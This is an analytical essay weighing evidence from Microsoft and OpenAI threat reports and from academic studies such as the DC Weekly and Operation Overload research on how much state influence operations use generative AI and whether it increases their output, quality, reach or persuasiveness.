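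That April, the Threat Analysis Center described China's experiments with AI memes, images and newsreaders. It also described a suspected fake audio clip from the day of Taiwan's presidential election, in which Terry Gou seemed to endorse another candidate after leaving the race. The team thought such content was doing little to sway audiences but warned that this could change.

Microsoft's 2024 annual report had similar findings. Chinese groups favoured AI images, Russian groups favoured AI audio, and Microsoft had not seen either persuade an audience. One fake that did spread that year used an actor and needed little AI. In September 2024, the Threat Analysis Center described the Russian video, which falsely accused Kamala Harris of a hit-and-run and drew millions of views.

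A year later Microsoft wrote that AI had helped make influence operations "more effective". That may be right, because the tools had improved a lot, but the 2025 report doesn't explain why the company changed its view. The report's impact scores start only in July 2024, so readers can't compare them with earlier years.

Microsoft (2026) published the next edition of the report on 1 October 2026. The contents list and web summary contain no updated count, and the main takeaways mention synthetic content only as background to other threats. Microsoft wrote that synthetic content erodes confidence in digital communications, making people easier to manipulate and less willing to trust legitimate sources.

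The lack of a new count isn't evidence that the surge ended, since the 2026 edition is mostly about how AI speeds up cyberattacks.

### What an AI developer can see

A company that runs an AI model has the prompts and drafts of propagandists who use it, so it doesn't have to guess from a finished video whether AI was involved. It also sees uses of AI that never reach the public, which Microsoft's count of posted content would miss. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts from China that asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins on several social networks and for help polishing reports on their own work.

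Developers' evidence is limited because each developer sees only how its own models are used. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators may use different models at different stages of their work. They can also run freely downloadable models on their own computers, where no developer monitors them. A fall in the number of banned accounts might therefore mean only that propagandists had switched to other models.

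OpenAI exposed 30 covert influence operations in the two and a half years to October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October, covers two of them. They are a useful test because OpenAI tried to measure each one's reach.

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long English articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran, and to write pitches to editors. Investigators found almost 100 articles under the seven names at about a dozen outlets. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reported that one outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, though that is weak evidence of how many people read the articles. The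 same operators generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which attracted few likes, views or replies.

*OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026), an agency story in The Straits Times, presented the case as an example of propaganda "on a mass scale". But the articles averaged six or seven a month from July 2025 to October 2026, which is too few to support that description.

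The first of these articles appeared in July 2025, the month of Microsoft's 200 figure, and OpenAI exposed the operation 15 months later. If Microsoft counts polished text, its total for that month could still be growing.

The Russian operation reached further while apparently using less AI-generated content. Its operators ran a fake think tank in Latin America, the Social Research Center. The center's local employees, who seem not to have known they were working for Russians, wrote most of its published material themselves. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior, and sometimes to forge leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings.

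By its own account, the group used a fake email address in May 2026 to pose as an education authority in Lima and tell schools to hold events about Ukraine that referred to Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. Matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. OpenAI warned that the group sometimes boasted of things it hadn't caused, so its claims of success need checking.

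OpenAI rates reach on a six-point scale that its investigator Ben Nimmo devised before he joined the company. Roughly, a category 2 operation has hardly spread beyond its own accounts, a category 4 operation has got into the news media, and a category 5 operation has been taken up by prominent people. OpenAI put the Iranian comments in category 2, the Iranian articles in category 4 and the Russian operation in category 5, the first it had rated that high. The scale measures how far a claim spreads, which Microsoft's count can't do, but not whether people believe it.

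These ratings fit an older pattern. OpenAI reported in *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) that its services had not significantly increased the audience of the operations it had caught. In a story KQED published at the time, Nimmo said that AI helps with volume and translation but doesn't solve the problem of distribution. OpenAI has an obvious interest in believing that its product makes little difference, but it also volunteered the category 5 rating, which is unflattering.

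Attribution is no easier for OpenAI than for Microsoft. OpenAI didn't name a specific group behind the Russian operation, although it found signs of a link to a reported successor to Yevgeny Prigozhin's influence business. The Iranian operation looked like the work of a company for hire. An earlier Russian operation that OpenAI (2025) described produced African news propaganda alongside advertisements for unlicensed gambling. Whether such cases count as state content depends on how much evidence of a government client one requires.

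### Studies of single campaigns

Academics can sometimes study the same operation before and after it started using AI. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues did this in *Generative propaganda* (2025) for DC Weekly, a fake American news site that belonged to a Russian influence operation. They collected nearly every post on the site and analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023.

Until 20 September that year, the operators copied articles from other sites, mostly The Gateway Pundit and the Russian broadcaster RT, and changed little besides the name of the source. They then began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles with a political slant, which made the wording original, but the facts, quotations and pictures still matched articles elsewhere. They revealed this by publishing some of the model's notes, including an explanation that the article favoured Republicans and Trump, as requested.

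Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. The site had slowed down in the two months before the switch, so Wack and colleagues compared the new output mainly with the busier period before that. They couldn't rule out other changes at the site. The war between Israel and Hamas also began 17 days after the switch and would have given any news site more to publish.

AI's boost to output is slightly odd, because copying an article takes less work than rewriting it. Output may have risen partly because the operators also used AI to choose articles. The leaked notes include scores for how important each story was, such as 75 for a Fox News article on alleged abuses at the US tax authority.

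Wack and colleagues also found that the site covered a wider range of topics. They used a statistical model to estimate how much of each article belonged to each of 28 topics, then calculated the entropy of that mix, which is zero for an article on a single topic and highest for one spread evenly over all 28. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, an increase of about 55%, though they describe it as almost twice as high. Because the average is over individual articles, it could also rise if each article mixed more topics while the site as a whole covered the same ones. Their observation that the site began to draw on more varied sources is better evidence.

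To test quality, researchers showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from before the site switched to AI and ten from after. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with the articles' main claims. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site about equally credible in both periods. AI therefore let the operators publish more articles without a clear drop in quality.

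DC Weekly drew its audience with more than a dozen invented stories that it helped to spread. On social media, tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated one story that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Wack and colleagues think the thousands of rewritten articles served mainly to make the site look like a real newspaper.

This study also supports the view that Microsoft's analysts don't count AI-written articles one by one. DC Weekly published about 94 articles a day on average, and presumably more after it adopted AI. At 94 a day, a single site would produce 200 articles in just over two days.

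Operation Overload, run by a Russian group that Microsoft tracks as Storm-1679, is a better match for Microsoft's chart because it produces fake videos and images that pose as the work of real news organisations. Reset Tech and CheckFirst, which monitor the operation, found 587 unique pieces of content in eight months, most made with AI tools, according to Reader Supported News' *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*. They had found 230 in the year to June 2024, so the monthly average rose nearly fourfold, from about 19 to about 73. That is close to the larger of the growth rates reported from Microsoft's chart.

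The comparison isn't exact, because the 587 include some items made without AI. Overload's fakes are also unusually easy to count, because its operators email them to journalists and fact-checkers with requests to investigate. Still, researchers outside Microsoft did their own count and found a similar rise over a similar period. CheckFirst also reported record numbers of targets and more elaborate impersonation in its *Webinar "Operation Overload"*.

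Studies that cover several campaigns reach different conclusions about quality. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a report for the social media analysis company Graphika, examined nine ongoing influence operations and found that AI had increased their speed and scale while quality stayed low. Sadek told NBC News (*Some of the largest online propaganda campaigns are using 'AI slop'*) that most of the operations' posts on Western social networks get little or no attention, as was the case before they used AI.

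Two Six Technologies, which sells analysis of foreign propaganda, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It trained software to recognise covert pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X and compared their posts from 2024, 2025 and 2026. It found the accounts using AI to add pictures, translate posts and stand out from low-quality AI content. The two companies may disagree because Graphika chose campaigns that researchers already knew, some of which made little effort to hide, whereas Two Six searched for accounts that nobody had publicly attributed. Two Six's results also depend on how often its software mistakes a sincere user for a covert one.

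The European Union's diplomatic service counts incidents, which are much larger units than the individual fakes Microsoft counted, so its total can't confirm or contradict Microsoft's. Its March 2025 report covered 505 incidents involving about 38,000 channels, or roughly 75 channels per incident.

### Does AI propaganda persuade people?

None of this establishes whether the content changes minds, which experiments can test most directly. One experiment from July 2025 concerns repetition. People tend to believe a claim more after seeing it several times, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Propagandists exploit this by posting the same message from many accounts, but identical posts look suspicious and are easy to detect.

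AI can reword a message so that each account posts a different version. In *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, researchers used ChatGPT to reword messages from two American disinformation campaigns and tested them on 1,200 Americans. The reworded messages made people more likely to think that others believed the false story, while identical copies did not. On most measures, though, the two had similar effects. The first result is relevant to Microsoft's idea of saturation, because it suggests that a flood of posts might work by making a fringe view look popular.

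Goldstein, Chao and colleagues ran the best-known earlier experiment, published as *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024). They took articles from real covert campaigns and had GPT-3, a model from 2020, write new ones making the same claims. Among Americans who read no article, 24% agreed with the claims, compared with 47% of those who read the original propaganda and nearly 44% of those who read GPT-3's version. Today's models write far better than GPT-3, so these results may understate how persuasive AI text can now be.

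But participants in an experiment are paid to read the article and answer questions about it immediately afterwards. On a social network, most people scroll past, and those who stop may know the subject, distrust the account or see a rebuttal in the first reply. Any change in opinion can also fade within days. Even if the effect were as strong on a social network, a GPT-3 article with 20 readers would persuade about four of them.

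### Volume, quality and reach

The sources agree most on volume. Microsoft, Graphika, Wack and colleagues, and the researchers following Operation Overload used different methods, and all found output rising as AI spread, but their absolute numbers have almost nothing in common. For comparison, Russia's Internet Research Agency, which had 400 staff and no generative AI, published almost 1,000 pieces a week at its height around the 2016 US election, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*.

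| Operation or count | Unit | Items per month | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All states, July 2025 (Microsoft) | AI content samples | Just over 200, if the chart is monthly | All items |
| Operation Overload, eight months to mid-2025 | Unique pieces of content | About 73 | Most items |
| DC Weekly, April to November 2023 | Articles | About 2,900 | Rewriting, from 20 September |
| Iranian fake journalists, 2025 to 2026 | Articles | 6 or 7 | Polishing text and pitches |
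| Internet Research Agency, 2016 peak | Posts, memes, comments and other items | About 4,300 | None |

Two hundred items a month is a small number compared with 2016. States could flood social networks long before they had AI if they could pay enough people. AI mainly lowers the cost, so a small contractor can attempt what once took a large office.

Some of the disagreement about quality comes from comparing different media. AI could already write passable news articles in 2023, as the DC Weekly survey found, but convincing video came later. According to Bot Mutiny, Darren Linvill, one of Wack's co-authors, told NPR that AI had helped the Iranian operators write authentically enough for legitimate outlets to publish them. That is partly true, but one of those outlets was the community section of Daily Kos, where staff don't review posts before publication.

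A count of content is least useful for judging reach. The hoax in Peru travelled as far as the European Parliament, but it would have added at most a handful of items to Microsoft's count. Most AI posts find almost no audience, and the exceptions usually depended on the credibility of a newspaper, a politician or a think tank with real employees. OpenAI found that, among the 30 operations it examined, those that got material into real news outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. Even a large audience doesn't prove an effect. The Internet Research Agency reached an estimated 126 million people on Facebook, and researchers still argue about whether it made any difference.
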